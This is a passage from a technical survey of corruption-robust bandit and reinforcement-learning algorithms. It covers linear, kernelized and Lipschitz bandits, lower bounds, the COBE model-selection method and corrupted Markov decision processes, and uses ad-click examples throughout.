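3. It sets θ̂ = (mG)⁻¹ Σ a·r, where the sum runs over the epoch.
4. It drops every action whose estimated reward is below the best estimate by more than 8√(d·ln(KT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where Z is an allowance for corruption.

A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the action with the greatest influence on the estimate it wants to change. Each unit of corruption can shift that estimate by up to d/m, so the learner needs Z = dC. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so the shift depends on the average influence of the actions. For any action b, the average of |bᵀG⁻¹a| over the design is at most the square root of the average of its square, which is √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ √d. The total shift is at most √d·C∞/m, so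 Z = √d·C∞ is enough.

Two examples with ten features show the difference. If ten ads share no features, the design gives each of them probability 1/10. A reward from ad A then has influence 10 on the estimate for A, and rewards from the other ads have none, so the average influence is 1. If there are instead 1,024 ads, one for each combination of ten features valued +1 or −1, drawing uniformly from them is an optimal design. The greatest influence is again 10, but the average is about 2.5, close to the limit of √10.

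The actions that survive an epoch of length m have gaps of at most about √(d/m) + Z/m. The next epoch is twice as long, so it adds about √(dm) + Z to the regret. Summing over about log₂ T epochs gives √(dT ln K) + Z up to logarithms. For an infinite set of actions, the proof uses a grid of up to T^d points instead, and the total becomes d√T + Z. This is d√T + √d·C∞ against a weak adversary and d√T + dC against a strong one, both the best possible up to logarithms. With ten features and a corruption of 1,000, the two corruption terms are 3,162 and 10,000.

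OFUL and CW-OFUL are deterministic, so their corruption term cannot be better than dC∞ even against a weak adversary. No known randomised algorithm achieves √d·C∞ when the action set changes from round to round, and the best known upper bound in that setting is still CW-OFUL's d√T + dC∞.

### When the linear model itself is wrong

Under uniform misspecification, where the linear model is off by at most ε for every action, C is at most εT and CW-OFUL has regret d√T + dεT. Algorithms designed for this case reduce the second term to √d·εT. With ten features, an error of 0.01 and a million rounds, that term falls from 100,000 to about 31,600. He et al. left open whether one algorithm can be optimal for both corruption and misspecification.

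A site may well model its good ads carefully and its bad ones poorly. Liu and colleagues therefore study errors proportional to the gap, where the model is off by at most ρΔ(a) for action a. With ρ = 0.05, it may be wrong by 0.005 for an ad with a gap of 0.1 and by 0.02 for one with a gap of 0.4. The total error over the actions the learner plays is then at most ρ times its regret. Suppose a corruption-robust algorithm has a regret of at most A√T + B·C. Ignoring the small difference between regret in the true and the linear model,

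regret ≤ A√T + B·ρ·regret,

so if Bρ is at most 1/2, the regret is at most 2A√T, as if the error hardly mattered. The actual theorem requires Bρ to be at most 1/4 and has a factor of 6 instead of 2. The learner does not need to know ρ.

This argument works only with the strong measure of corruption, because the weak one counts the error of the worst action in every round, even after the learner has stopped playing it. Since B is about d for linear bandits, the argument allows ρ up to about 1/d. Liu and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that allows ρ up to about 1/√d, and they prove that sublinear regret is impossible for much larger values. An earlier paper had conjectured that a constant ρ would be acceptable.

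### Adversarial rewards with corrupted observations

In an adversarial linear bandit, the weights θₜ change from round to round, and the learner competes with the best fixed action. Allowing arbitrary θₜ doesn't cover corruption, because a change in θₜ changes the rewards of all actions linearly, whereas corruption can affect a single action. Regret is also defined differently, since it includes the effect of changes in θₜ but is calculated from the rewards before corruption.

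Learners for this problem draw an action aₜ from a distribution, estimate θₜ by Σₜ⁻¹aₜrₜ, and feed the estimates to an FTRL algorithm. Here Σₜ is the average of aaᵀ under that distribution. If a weak adversary corrupts round t by at most mₜ, it can bias the estimated reward of an action b by up to mₜ·√(bᵀΣₜ⁻¹b). This error can be large if the learner rarely explores the direction of b, and b may be the best action.

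Liu and colleagues offset the error by adding a bonus for directions that the learner explores little. Earlier bonuses offset the error separately in each round, which led to a regret term of √d times the squared measure C_sq,∞. The new bonus uses a single matrix B that never shrinks and grows just enough to dominate every Σₜ⁻¹ so far. Let z be the value of √(bᵀBb) at the end of the run. The total error for action b is at most C∞·z, and the bonus subtracts αz² from it for some factor α. The difference is at most C∞²/(4α) for any z. The bonuses add about αd to the regret, so choosing α = C∞/√d makes both terms of order √d·C∞. The regret is d√T + √d·C∞, as in the case of fixed weights.

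The algorithm has to solve a fixed-point problem in each round, because the bonus and the distribution depend on each other. A solution always exists, but finding it may take too long. A version without the fixed point has a corruption term of about d·C∞.

Against a strong adversary, the difficulty is that the rewards of rare actions can get very large weights in the estimate. The 2024 algorithm of Liu and colleagues avoids such weights by rejecting any sampled action far out in the tail of the distribution. To combine this with the bonus, it has to work in a space of about d² dimensions, which raises the regret to √(d³T) + dC. The algorithm is unlikely to run in polynomial time. A polynomial-time variant has regret d³√T + d^2.5·C. With ten features, the term that doesn't depend on C is 100 times the benchmark.

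Di and Gu removed the extra factor of √d in October 2026. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, gives every action i a radius rᵢ that never decreases over the run. It constructs the reward estimates so that a corruption of size c shifts the estimate for action i by at most 3c·rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew. A rarely drawn action can still have a large radius, but the adversary can no longer use it to greatly distort other actions' estimates. Over the whole run, the error in action i's estimate is at most 3C times the final value of rᵢ.

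The regulariser then includes a bonus proportional to each action's radius, large enough to cancel this error for every action the learner might be compared with. Whenever an action's radius grows, the bonus adds to the regret in proportion to that growth times the probability of playing the action. Di and Gu choose the radii jointly with the probabilities so that this weighted growth totals order d, up to logarithms. With a bonus of about 3C per unit of radius, corruption therefore adds about dC to the regret.

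For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT ln K) + dC with high probability. For a general action set, the learner can run the algorithm on a fine grid, which gives d√T + dC. This settles the best possible rate, but the algorithm is impractical because the grid may need about (2T)^d points, or 10⁶³ for ten features and a million rounds. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate.

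The constants are large even for a small action set. With ten features, 100 actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the published regret bound is about 1.9 million for uncorrupted observations. The largest possible regret is 2 million, because rewards lie between −1 and 1. Each unit of corruption adds about 1,100 to the bound, compared with 10 if the corruption term were exactly dC.

The following table leaves out constants and logarithms.

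| Algorithm | Rewards and actions | Regret | Adversary | Must the learner know the corruption? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged ellipsoid | Fixed weights, changing actions | dC∞√T | Weak | Yes | One regression per round |
| CW-OFUL | Fixed weights, changing actions | d√T + dC | Strong | Yes | One weighted regression per round |
| Robust phased elimination | Fixed weights, K fixed actions | √(dT ln K) + d^1.5·C | Strong | Yes | One design per phase |
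| Randomized phased elimination | Fixed weights, fixed actions | d√T + √d·C∞, or d√T + dC | Weak, or strong | No for C∞, at the price of a logarithm; yes for C | One design per epoch; impractical grid for infinite sets |
| FTRL with growing bonus | Adversarial, fixed actions | d√T + √d·C∞ | Weak | No, at the price of a logarithm | Fixed-point problem in each round |
| Exponential weights in d² dimensions | Adversarial, fixed actions | √(d³T) + dC | Strong | Yes | Probably not polynomial |
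| CRW-FTRL | Adversarial, K fixed actions | √(dT ln K) + dC | Strong | Yes | Max–min problem in each round |
| CRW-FTRL on a grid | Adversarial, general fixed set | d√T + dC | Strong | Yes | Exponential in d |

### Kernelized bandits

Many reward functions are smooth without being linear. The click rate of an ad may rise with its size up to a point and then fall. A kernelized bandit, also called a Gaussian-process bandit, assumes only that actions with similar settings have similar rewards. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two actions, and the reward function has a bounded norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates. The learner predicts the reward at x from the past rewards y by

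μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹y, with variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the similarities of x to the past actions and M contains the similarities of the past actions to each other. This is ridge regression with a possibly infinite number of features, and σ(x) plays the part of the uncertainty u(x).

Since d may be infinite, the bounds instead use the maximum information gain γ_T, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + M/λ) over all choices of T actions. It measures how much T noisy observations can reveal about the function. For the linear kernel, γ_T is about d ln T. For the squared-exponential kernel in D dimensions, whose functions are very smooth, it grows like (ln T)^(D+1). For the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, whose functions are rougher, it grows like T^(D/(2ν+D)), up to logarithms.

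*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) began the study of corruption in kernelized bandits. Its algorithm, Fast-Slow GP-UCB, randomly chooses between a fast copy of the learner and a slow, robust one, similar to the two-copy race of Lykouris and colleagues. It also enlarges the confidence bounds, which increases regret as it does for OFUL. The corruption term in such regret bounds is of order C√(Tγ_T).

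Bogunovic, Li, Krause and Scarlett (2022) reduced the corruption term to C·γ_T^1.5 in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*. In each epoch, their algorithm selects a small set of informative actions and plays each one many times, so that corrupted rewards are averaged with many uncorrupted ones. For the linear kernel, the corruption term is d^1.5·C up to logarithmic factors, the same as for robust phased elimination in linear bandits.

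The improvement depends on how smooth the function is. For one-dimensional Matérn functions with ν = 5/2 and a million rounds, γ_T is about 10 before constants and logarithms. Each unit of corruption adds about 32 to the new regret bound and about 3,200 to the old one. The new bound is smaller when γ_T is below √T, which for Matérn kernels means a dimension below 2ν. In ten dimensions with ν = 5/2, the old bound is smaller, although neither is very useful.

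### Lipschitz and generalized linear rewards

Lipschitz bandits assume even less, only that the mean rewards of two actions differ by at most the distance between them, and corruption does more harm here than in any of the settings above. Suppose the actions are the points between 0 and 1, divided into cells of width r. One cell may contain an action that is better than the rest by about r. A strong adversary can hide it by lowering the reward by r whenever the learner plays in that cell, and its budget C lasts for C/r such plays. To be sure of finding the good cell, the learner has to play each of the 1/r cells more than C/r times, losing about r each time, for a total loss of about C/r.

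The search takes C/r² rounds, so it uses all T rounds when r = √(C/T), and the loss is then √(CT). With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the loss is about 31,600, compared with T^(2/3) = 10,000 without corruption. The same calculation in D dimensions gives C^(1/(D+1))·T^(D/(D+1)), so corruption does not just add a multiple of C to the regret. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) gives algorithms with sublinear regret against weak and strong adversaries, even if the learner does not know C, and a matching lower bound for the strong case.

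Uncertainty weighting extends to many nonlinear models because it needs only a regression and a measure of how unsure the learner was. Ye, Xiong, Gu and Zhang (2023) applied it to general classes of reward functions in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm's regret is of order √T + C, multiplied by factors that depend on how rich the class is.

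In a generalized linear model, the mean reward is a fixed increasing function of xᵀθ*. For yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, this is usually the logistic function, which keeps the click rate between 0 and 1. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2025) studies a version in which the learner shows two items, a user says which is better, and the adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. Weighted maximum-likelihood estimation gives a regret of (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the function over the relevant range. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 where the two answers are equally likely and about 0.01 where one has a probability of 1 per cent. If users agree almost unanimously on some comparisons, both terms of the bound can be about a hundred times larger than for a linear model.

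Heavy-tailed rewards, such as purchase amounts, are a further difficulty because they occasionally take huge values that look much like corruption, even without an adversary. In *Corruption-Robust Variance-Aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Yu, Baek, Li and Sun (2025) replace the squared error in the regression with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below a threshold and linear above it. A single reward of 1,000 then affects the estimate no more than one just above the threshold, whether a customer or an adversary produced it. Their regret bound has one term that grows with the square root of the summed reward variances and another proportional to the corruption.

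## Lower bounds and the cost of not knowing the corruption level

An adversary with a budget of C can make any learner lose at least C/2 real clicks on average. The proof generalises the earlier example, in which an adversary makes two ads look alike. Hiding a gap of Δ uses Δ of corruption per visitor on average, so the budget lasts for C/Δ visitors. Under one of the two orderings of the ads, the learner shows the weaker ad to at least half of these visitors and loses Δ each time, for a total of at least C/2.

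The lower bound does not depend on the gap Δ, as long as the run lasts at least C/Δ rounds. With C = 1,000, the adversary can hide a gap of 0.1 for 10,000 visitors or a gap of 0.01 for 100,000 visitors, and the learner loses at least 500 clicks either way. Lykouris and colleagues give the version with a gap of 1 and note that it applies regardless of how well the learner does on clean data.

The argument holds even if the learner knows C and randomises, and even if the adversary acts before the learner draws its arm. It applies only to clean regret, since Ito's square-root bound is for corrupted regret.

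### Why a strong adversary costs d times as much

Consider d actions that share no features, which makes the linear bandit an ordinary bandit with d arms. One arm, picked at random, always pays 1, and the others always pay 0. A strong adversary replaces the good arm's reward with 0 the first C times the learner plays it. The learner may know all of this except which arm is good. Its first dC/2 rounds go as follows:

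1. While every observed reward is 0, the learner's choices do not depend on which arm is good.
2. It has dC/2 plays to distribute, so at most half of the arms can get C plays or more.
3. With probability at least 1/2, the good arm is therefore one that gets fewer than C plays, and the learner has seen nothing but zeros.
4. In that case, the learner has played bad arms in more than dC/2 − C rounds and lost 1 in each.

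With ten arms and C = 1,000, the learner has at least a 50% chance of regret above 4,000 in the first 5,000 rounds. Both He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues credit the lower bound of order dC to a 2021 paper by Bogunovic and others. Because of this bound, CW-OFUL's corruption term cannot be improved. For ordinary K-armed bandits, the same argument gives a lower bound of order KC. Liu and colleagues cite an algorithm by Hajiesmaili and others (2020) that matches it even when the rewards are adversarial.

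A weak adversary can do much less damage here if the learner randomises. The adversary does not know when the learner will play the good arm, so it has to suppress that arm in every round, and a budget of 1,000 lasts for 1,000 rounds. A learner that draws arms uniformly until it sees a reward loses about 900 in those rounds and about 9 more before it finds the good arm. Other action sets are harder. A lower bound by Lattimore and others (2020), originally for misspecified linear models, shows that a weak adversary can force a loss of order √d·C∞.

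A learner must randomise to gain this advantage. A weak adversary can predict a deterministic learner's actions and so keep C∞ equal to C, which means the lower bound for strong adversaries applies. Liu and colleagues conclude that every deterministic algorithm for linear bandits has regret of at least order d√T + dC∞ on some problem.

They also show that a deterministic algorithm can achieve regret of d√T + √d·C_sq, where C_sq is the squared measure of corruption. The two results are compatible because C_sq can be much larger than C∞. If the adversary changes 1,000 out of a million rewards by 1 each, C∞ is 1,000 and C_sq is about 31,600. With ten features, √d·C_sq is then about 100,000, compared with 10,000 for dC∞.

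### The price of logarithmic regret on clean data

If a learner does very well on clean data, a regret term linear in the corruption C can be unavoidable, even when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument of Auer and Chiang. Suppose a learner's pseudo-regret is at most a constant times ln T / Δ on every clean two-armed problem. Then for any small constant a, there is a problem with corruption of about T^a on which the learner's regret is also of order T^a, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

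The proof starts with a clean problem in which ad A has a click rate of 40 per cent and ad B 50 per cent:

1. The learner shows A only on the order of ln T / Δ² times in the whole run.
2. Divide part of the run into stretches, each twice as long as everything before it, so that a stretch lasts from visitor C to visitor 3C. The number of stretches is proportional to ln T, so there is one in which the learner shows A only a constant number of times on average.
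3. Now change the problem so that A's true click rate is 60 per cent. For the first C visitors, the adversary makes A look like a 40 per cent ad, and then it stops.
4. From visitor C to visitor 3C, the learner shows A a few times. There is a fixed chance that the responses look like those of a 40 per cent ad, and the learner then keeps showing B.

With C = 10,000, the adversary uses about 2,000 units of corruption. On the corrupted rewards, the learner gains about 1,000 clicks over A in the first phase by showing B, and loses about 2,000 in the second. It can later recover at most a logarithmic amount of this loss, so its regret is about 1,000.

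Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret on clean data, yet its regret under corruption grows only with √C∞. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the Tsallis-INF guarantee is on pseudo-regret, which is an average over runs. When the learner notices the change soon after visitor C, its regret is about −1,000, and such runs can offset the bad ones. Lykouris and colleagues prefer guarantees that hold with high probability because averages can hide the losses in bad runs. They also show that accepting a slightly worse clean rate does not help much. If the clean rate is (ln T)^(1+α) with α below 1, the expected regret can still be almost as large as T^a when negative values are counted as zero.

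However, the fixed chance in step 4 can be extremely small. A learner that plays an inferior arm about as often as Tsallis-INF does would show A about ln 3 / Δ² = 110 times in the stretch. The proof guarantees a probability of only ½ · (2/3)^220, or about 10^−39. The true probability is larger, but the result does not rule out good regret at ordinary confidence levels in runs of practical length.

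### Unknown corruption and a strong adversary

Not knowing C matters far more when the adversary is strong. He and colleagues prove that if a learner's expected regret on clean problems is at most R, a strong adversary can force regret proportional to T with corruption of order R/d. There are again d arms without shared features, and rewards have no noise:

1. In the clean problem, arm 1 pays 1/4 and every other arm pays 1/8. Each play of another arm loses 1/8, so the learner plays these arms at most 8R times in total on average.
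2. One of these d − 1 arms, say arm 2, gets at most 8R/(d−1) plays on average. By Markov's inequality, it gets fewer than 16R/(d−1) plays with probability at least 1/2.
3. In the corrupted problem, arm 2 really pays 3/8 and is the best arm. The adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 whenever the learner plays it, until it has used up 4R/(d−1) of corruption. This is enough for 16R/(d−1) plays.
4. Until then, both problems give the learner identical feedback. With probability at least 1/2, the adversary never runs out, and the learner loses at least 1/8 in every round in which it does not play arm 2.

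If T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and R is the benchmark d√T = 10,000, the adversary needs a budget of about 4,400, which covers about 17,800 plays of arm 2. With probability at least 1/2, the learner plays arm 2 fewer times than that and loses at least 122,800.

A learner given the budget would not rely on an arm's average until it had played the arm more than 17,800 times. Playing all nine inferior arms that often would lose about 20,000 on the clean problem, twice what R allows. The learner has to incur this loss before it can tell whether there is any corruption.

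In CW-OFUL, the learner makes this choice by setting the input C̄, the corruption level to guard against. The regret is of order d√T + dC̄ if the true C is at most C̄, and there is no useful guarantee if C is larger. The table compares this bound with the lower bound for T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, taking R to be CW-OFUL's bound without its constants and logarithms.

| Corruption level C̄ set by the learner | Clean regret R = d√T + dC̄ | Corruption that defeats any learner with this R | Loss it forces, with probability at least 1/2 |
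|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4,400 | 122,800 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 8,900 | 120,600 |
| 3,000 | 40,000 | 17,800 | 116,100 |
| 5,000 | 60,000 | 26,700 | 111,700 |

Corruption tolerance and clean regret rise together. CW-OFUL has the best possible tradeoff up to constants and logarithms, but the values in the second-to-last column are several times those in the first, so a better algorithm might tolerate somewhat more corruption. Setting C̄ = √T is a natural choice because it does not change the order of the clean regret. Liu and colleagues note that this choice gives regret of order √T + C² for every C, ignoring d, since C² exceeds T once C exceeds √T. With clean regret of order T^0.75, a learner can tolerate corruption of order T^0.75/d, about 3,200 here.

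A learner with lower regret on clean data is easier to defeat. The proof uses only the learner's regret on the one clean problem in step 1, where a good stochastic learner loses about ln T / Δ = 110 per inferior arm, or about 1,000 in total. A strong adversary needs a budget of only about 440 to force this learner to lose more than 124,000 with probability at least 1/2. In general, corruption of order ln T is enough to force a loss of order T against such a learner. Therefore, without being told C, no learner can guarantee regret of order C + ln T against a strong adversary, either on average or with high confidence.

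This impossibility result requires both a strong adversary and an unknown C. If C is known, CW-OFUL's regret is of order d√T + dC. If the adversary is weak and the learner randomises, hiding arm 2 for the whole run takes a quarter of a unit of corruption per round, or 250,000 in total, instead of 4,400. A deterministic learner lacks this protection.

### Model selection against a weak adversary

Wei and colleagues show that not knowing C∞ raises regret by only logarithmic factors when the adversary is weak. Their method, COBE, turns an algorithm that requires the corruption level as an input into one that doesn't. It runs many copies of this base algorithm, each set for a different corruption level, and discards a copy when the rewards show that its level was too low.

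The base algorithm takes a corruption level θ as input. With high probability, at every time t at which the corruption so far is at most θ, its regret so far must be at most

√(β₁t) + β₂θ + β₃,

for some known numbers β₁, β₂ and β₃. The bound has to hold throughout the run because COBE may stop at any time. Nothing is required of the base algorithm once corruption exceeds θ. CW-OFUL fits this form with β₁ of about d² and β₂ of about d, up to logarithms.

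With a million rounds and CW-OFUL as the base algorithm, COBE proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the level 2^k closest to √T from above, here 2^10 = 1,024. It creates eleven copies for the levels 1,024, 2,048 and so on up to 2^20, which exceeds the largest possible corruption.
2. In each round, it draws one copy at random and lets it choose the action. The copy for level 2^i has probability 2^(k−i−1) if i is above k, so the second copy gets a quarter of the rounds, the third an eighth and the last one in 2,048. The first copy gets the remaining rounds, just over half.
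3. Only the copy that chose the action learns from the reward. A copy drawn with probability α receives about a fraction α of the corruption, so its input θ is about 1.25·α·2^i plus a logarithmic allowance. The first part is about 640 for every copy.
4. After each round, it divides every copy's total reward by the copy's probability, to estimate what the copy would have earned by playing in every round.
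5. It compares each pair of copies. If the less robust copy's estimate is lower than the other's by more than its own regret bound and chance can explain, the comparison fails. COBE then discards the first copy, raises k by one and starts again from step 1 with fresh copies.

With high probability, a comparison fails only if the corruption so far exceeds 2^k. If C∞ is 5,000, COBE may discard the levels 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, but it is very unlikely to discard 8,192. It may also keep a level that is too low if the corruption does too little harm to make the comparison fail.

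The regret stays low in that case too. As long as no comparison fails, no copy's estimated reward is far below that of the first copy whose level is high enough. If this copy has level 2^i and is drawn with probability α, its regret bound has to be divided by α to cover the whole run. The corruption term dθ/α becomes about d·2^i, which is of order dC∞. The clean term becomes d√(T/α), which is of order d√(T·C∞/2^k). Since 2^k is at least √T, this is at most d√(√T·C∞), and so at most of order d√T + dC∞. Starting from a much lower level would make this term larger. The total for COBE is

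Õ( √(β₁T) + β₂C∞ + β₃ ),

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. He and colleagues note that COBE with CW-OFUL therefore has a regret of d√T + dC∞ without knowing C∞. Applied to randomized phased elimination, the same reduction gives d√T + √d·C∞, as Liu and colleagues point out. They also cite an extension to adversarial rewards by Jin and others (2024).

COBE needs long runs before its comparisons can rule out a copy. With δ = 0.01, the published margin for chance between the first two copies is about 69,000 clicks after a million rounds. The allowances for the two copies' corruption levels and regret add about 68,000 more, even without the constants in CW-OFUL's bound. In the ten-ad example, the best and worst ads differ by only 100,000 clicks over a million visitors, which is less than the combined margin of about 137,000, so COBE would almost never discard a copy in that time.

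For problems in which one policy is best by at least Δ and contexts do not change the mean rewards, Wei and colleagues add a second stage that can lower the clean part of the regret from √T to order 1/Δ. This version, G-COBE, first runs the copies for a limited time, then mostly plays the policy that the first copy played most. It occasionally runs COBE on all the other policies to check that none is as good. If the estimated gap shrinks too much, G-COBE returns to the first stage with a higher corruption level. Once the first stage would need more than T rounds, it switches to plain COBE.

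Like the multi-layer race, COBE depends on a weak adversary. In the construction by He and colleagues, the adversary lowers the reward of arm 2, the best arm, whichever copy plays it. All copies then record 1/8 for that arm, so their rewards agree and no comparison fails.

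## Exploration in Markov decision processes with corrupted episodes

COBE also removes the need to know the corruption level in Markov decision processes (MDPs), but a robust base algorithm is harder to build for an MDP than for a bandit. A false reward in a bandit distorts the estimate of one arm, or of arms with similar features, whereas a false transition in an MDP distorts the estimated value of every state that leads to it. The learner's policy also determines which states it will see again.

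### A chain of three pages

Suppose an online shop has a landing page, a product page and a checkout. On the landing page it can show an ad, which pays 0.5 and ends the visit, or a link to the product page. On the product page it can show an ad, which pays 0.3 and ends the visit, or a link to the checkout. A visitor who reaches the checkout buys something, which pays 1. Links pay nothing, but visitors always follow them, so the best policy is to show both links, for a value of 1 per visit.

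Suppose a learner has tried each link on a website ten times. An adversary falsifies one record, so that a visitor who went from the product page to the checkout seems to have left the site. The estimated value of the link on the product page falls from 1 to 0.9. When the learner solves the Bellman equation backwards, the estimated value of the link on the landing page also falls to 0.9, although all ten records of that link are genuine. In a chain of twenty pages, one false transition on the nineteenth would also lower the estimates for the eighteen pages before it.

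If the adversary falsifies six of the ten records, the links on the product page and the landing page both seem to be worth 0.4. A greedy learner then shows the landing-page ad to everyone and loses 0.5 per visit. Visitors no longer reach the product page, so the learner never collects the genuine data that would correct its mistake. Checking the landing-page data more carefully would not help, because that data is accurate.

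The methods that work for corrupted bandits all have problems in Markov decision processes. Optimistic learners such as UCBVI explore chains efficiently, because they plan a route to pages they know little about, but they are as easy to mislead as UCB. Elimination explores too slowly. A learner that picks at random among the actions it has not yet ruled out reaches the checkout in one visit out of four, and in a chain of twenty pages in one visit out of 524,288. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that naive elimination can have regret exponential in H. FTRL methods divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it, and nobody has found an easy way to extend this correction to false transitions.

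### Layers that take over in mid-episode

SUPERVISED.C, an algorithm by Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, combines optimism with the layers of the multi-layer race. As in the race, layer ℓ learns from about a 2^−ℓ share of the data, which protects it against up to about 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

Running the layers separately fails because of what the paper calls trajectory mismatch. Suppose a fast layer shows the link on the landing page and wrongly shows the ad on the product page, while a slow layer currently favours the ad on the landing page. If the slow layer always controls whole episodes, it never sees the product page and cannot correct the fast layer's mistake there. SUPERVISED.C therefore lets slow layers take over partway through an episode:

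1. Before the episode, every layer computes a policy, from the slowest layer to the fastest. Each runs a version of UCBVI, restricted to the actions that the next slower layer has left active. In every state, it passes on only the actions whose upper confidence bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
2. The fastest layer starts the episode. At each step, the learner may switch from the current layer ℓ to a slower layer n, with probability 2^−(n−ℓ)/(2nH). It never switches back to a faster layer.
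3. At the end, the learner adds the episode to the data of the layer that was in charge last.

The slow layer now sometimes takes over on the product page and learns how much reward its own policy would collect from there. The learner recomputes the active actions before every episode, so it never drops an action permanently.

Each layer ℓ also uses the smaller of two upper bounds on an action's value. One uses only the layer's own data, with a small allowance for corruption. The other uses all the data, with an allowance proportional to 2^ℓ/N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s. The second bound is necessary because UCBVI, unlike elimination, never establishes that an action is inferior, so a slow layer with little data could not otherwise correct the faster ones.

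Against a weak adversary, with high probability and leaving out logarithms and powers of H, regret is at most of order

(C + 1) · ( min{√(SAT), G} + SA(S + C) ),

where C counts corrupted episodes. The gap complexity G corresponds to the sum of 1/Δ(a) in bandits. It adds up terms of order 1/gap, where the gap is the value lost by taking a particular wrong action in a particular state. Corruption multiplies the clean rate, as it does in the race. The running cost is modest, since each episode requires one backward pass for each of about log₂ T layers, or about 20 for a million episodes.

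### Treating whole policies as arms

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) applies BARBAR with every policy as an arm to make the dependence on C additive rather than multiplicative. Even a small MDP with ten states, two actions and ten steps has 2^100 policies, or about 10^30, which is far too many to try one by one.

The exploration routine ESTALL collects one set of episodes and reassembles the recorded pieces to simulate every policy. Without corruption, it estimates the value of every policy in a set Π to within ε from about ln|Π|/ε² episodes, ignoring factors that depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length. Because the dependence on |Π| is logarithmic, a set of 10^30 policies contributes a factor of only about 69. Corrupted transitions can prevent the routine from finishing on schedule,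 but only if their total exceeds about 1/ε. An overrun therefore indicates heavy corruption, and the learner tries again with fresh data.

The paper measures reward and transition corruption separately. C_r adds up the largest change to any reward at each step, and C_p adds up the largest change to any distribution over next states. In the shop, redirecting a visitor from the checkout to the exit counts as 2, because one probability falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Against a weak adversary, regret is of order

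min{√T, P} + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r),

where P is a gap complexity defined on policies. If all transitions are genuine, C_p is zero and corruption adds only C_r. The squared term therefore comes entirely from false transitions.

A second algorithm eliminates policies using wider confidence intervals and has regret of order √T + (C_p + C_r)² against a strong adversary. Neither algorithm is practical, because the exploration routine is computationally inefficient and the learner has to keep an estimate for every policy on its list.

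### Additive corruption at the cost of UCBVI

If the learner knows the corruption level θ, it can add an allowance of order θ/N(s, a) to UCBVI's bonus. Over the whole run, the allowances for one state-action pair sum to θ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), or about θ ln T. Summed over all state-action pairs, they add about SAθ to the regret, ignoring the logarithm, just as widened intervals add KC in a bandit with K arms.

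Wei and colleagues use a variant of UCBVI whose regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAθ, up to logarithms and powers of H, as the base algorithm for COBE and G-COBE. Regret against a weak adversary is then of order

min{1/Δ, √T} + C,

leaving out S, A and H. Here Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. C is the total change to the Bellman operator, which counts even a completely falsified episode as at most 2H. The linear dependence on C matches a lower bound by Wu and others (2021), who had already achieved it for a known C. The running cost is close to that of UCBVI, since only one copy of the base algorithm acts in each episode.

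The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, each with total reward at most 1, leaving out S, A, H, logarithms and constants. It also ignores differences in how C is counted. Comparison with the √((1+C)T) bound from Zhang and others (2021) shows that an additive C² term is better than a multiplicative dependence on C only when there is little corruption.

| Result | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
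|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | (1+C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| Zhang and others | √((1+C)T) | 3,320 | 10,050 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The policy gap Δ can be much smaller than the gaps in G. Suppose only one visitor in a hundred reaches a certain page, where the wrong action loses 0.5. The gap at that page is 0.5, but a policy that makes only this mistake is 0.005 worse than the best one, so 1/Δ is at least 200. Wei and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can achieve min{G, √T} + C when transitions are also corrupted.

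### Adversarial rewards and genuine transitions

Best-of-both-worlds algorithms for MDPs assume that the adversary changes rewards but not transitions, so everything the learner finds out about the transitions remains useful. These algorithms usually apply FTRL to occupancy measures, which list the probability that a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. If the shop shows the first link to 90 per cent of visitors and always shows the second, the list contains 0.1 for the ad on the landing page and 0.9 for each of the two links. The policy's expected loss is the sum of each probability multiplied by the corresponding loss, so the MDP becomes a linear problem.

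A learner that doesn't know the transitions also doesn't know the probability by which to divide an observed loss, so it keeps a confidence set of plausible transition probabilities and divides by the largest visiting probability the set allows. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) used this approach to extend best-of-both-worlds guarantees to unknown transitions. Wei and colleagues give the bound min{G + √(GC), √T}. The √(GC) term comes from the self-bounding argument for Tsallis-INF and, as in bandits, applies to regret on the corrupted rewards.

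Policy optimisation avoids working with the whole list of probabilities by running a separate bandit algorithm in every state. In state s, the loss of an action is its long-term loss, including everything that follows under the learner's current policy πₜ. Regret against a fixed policy π then splits into a sum over states:

Regret = Σₛ q(s) · Σₜ [ average loss of πₜ's actions in s − average loss of π's actions in s ],

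where q(s) is the probability that π visits s.

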